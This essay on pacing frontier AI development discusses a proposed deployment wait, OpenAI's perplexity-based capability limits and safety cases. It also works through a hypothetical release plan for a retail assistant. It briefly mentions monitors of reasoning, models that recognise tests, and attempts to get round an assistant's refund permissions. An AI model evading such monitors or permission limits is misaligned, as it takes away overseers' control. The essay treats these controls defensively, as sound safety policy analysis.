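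A 90-day wait would set a developer's research back by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, they could do in 75 days what takes 90 with the previous one, so they would lose 15 days. If it would double their speed, they would lose 45. The rule therefore delays research most when AI is speeding it up most, which is when Amodei thinks people most need the extra time. But the delay recurs with every model covered. If one arrived every six weeks, researchers would always be at least two models behind.

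Some critics find the plan too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development until federal rules are in place. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk assessments but expects that an unwilling company could game them.

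### Pachocki's shared limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on capability limits. In September he called for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, he proposed a way to measure when a limit had been reached.

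*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Its logarithm, the *log-perplexity*, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37%.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
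|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics after an upgrade |
| Possible future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

These small changes in the score came with large changes in ability, and Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives one example, a successor to the kind of monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects AI to help produce major advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring can improve. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*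 (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the proposal.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. It also reports an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that developers' scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its own code. A shared test set would make scores easier to compare, but every developer would have to keep it out of its training data.

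Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they came out almost three years apart and OpenAI had learned to train reasoning models in between. A limit based on perplexity alone would barely have reflected that progress. Pachocki proposes combining it with other measurements. The developers would also have to take care not to violate antitrust law, which is the subject of *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

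### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to justify deploying the system, rather than deploying it unless reviewers find a reason to stop.

Suppose the assistant's developer claims that the retailer's assistant can't issue a refund above £200 without approval. The safety case might cite the permission settings, 5,000 failed attempts to get around them, and a monitor that would catch a successful attempt. If nobody has reviewed the attempts yet, the case is incomplete and the developer has to delay the release. A review backlog would then slow deployment without anyone having to declare an emergency.

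OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September that describe safety cases as "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. The guidelines recommend tamper-proof records, a monitor that can pause training automatically, and limits on how often a model may recognise tests. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

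The Insider reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research workload in which a model acted as an agent. The company acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing releases. But it still writes its own safety cases and decides whether they are good enough, so an outside assessor should at least be able to read the evidence.

### The case against slowing down

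Slowing deployment also delays a system's benefits. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. If defenders get such a tool later, some flaws will go unfixed for longer. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* argues that the case for pacing depends on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that preparing to slow down is a good response. Unless all three are true, the lost benefits are hard to justify.

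Foreign developers might not slow down. Hot Air points out that Amodei's law would bind only American companies, while Chinese companies published new model weights almost every month in 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of those models, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. If that gap reflects the two models' overall ability, US developers have much less time to spare than the six to 12 months that Amodei estimates their lead rarely exceeds.

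AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable US models to draw on. That may be true of Chinese companies that copy American models, but less so of those that do their own research. An international agreement would address the problem more directly. But Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Chinese state media called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook", and President Trump also rejected it.

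Regulation may also favour the companies that help to write it. Hot Air objects that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic could burden much smaller competitors, because it covers models trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. A law could exempt smaller developers, as the framework Anthropic published in June did. That framework used the same threshold but covered only developers that had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

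Industry influence could also make a law too weak. Tech Trenches says the draft bill Anthropic promoted in October let the government seek a court order against a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead later said the company would revise that part. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wants to judge Anthropic by its lobbying instead of Amodei's essays. Researchers at the AI Futures Project warn that a weak approval system could let companies continue dangerous work with official approval.

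Finally, slowing deployment limits what developers can learn from use. Before GPT-3, researchers trying to make AI safe had no general-purpose language model to study and worked mostly on theory. A long pause could leave researchers preparing for systems they don't understand. This is a strong argument against holding everything back, but a weaker argument against slowing down when a developer already has more findings than its staff can investigate. That developer would learn more by working through those findings than by collecting new ones, and it could still observe some real use through staged access.

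### Deciding on a release with a growing backlog

Suppose the developer of the retailer's assistant plans to release a version in four weeks that can book repairs and issue refunds by itself. Reviewers have found 13 severe faults that engineers haven't fixed yet. A fault is severe if it could injure someone or let the assistant act without permission. Reviewers find six more severe faults each week and engineers fix four, so 21 would still be open on the planned release date.

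Staged access would expose fewer customers to these faults but would not shrink the backlog. Ten of the 13 faults, and four of the six new ones each week, involve the assistant's new ability to act, so the developer switches that ability off for customers and its own staff, except in isolated tests. It also moves engineers from new features to repairs, which raises fixes to eight a week.

The engineers start with the three faults in ordinary answers. Two more arrive during the week, so they can fix all five and still have time for three other faults. Once the five fixes pass their retests, the developer can release the restricted version. The total backlog now falls by two faults a week, so clearing it will take at least six and a half weeks.

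Releasing the restricted version early is worthwhile because the old version has faults too. If the old one gives 20 dangerous answers a week and the new one gives five, each week of delay means 15 more dangerous answers.

The developer sets four conditions in advance for switching on repairs and refunds:

1. Every severe fault has a fix that works on test cases its authors have not seen.
2. Reviewers work the same hours as before and find no more than one new severe fault a week for four weeks.
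3. The exact version to be released passes 30,000 representative tests without an unauthorised action.
4. Someone with no responsibility for meeting the release date reads the evidence and has the power to refuse.

Without the second condition, the backlog could shrink because reviewers had stopped looking. If the developer hasn't met all four conditions after 12 weeks, it abandons this version and trains another from the same base model. If it has met them, it switches the function on for 1% of customers. The function switches itself off if the monitor detects an unauthorised refund.
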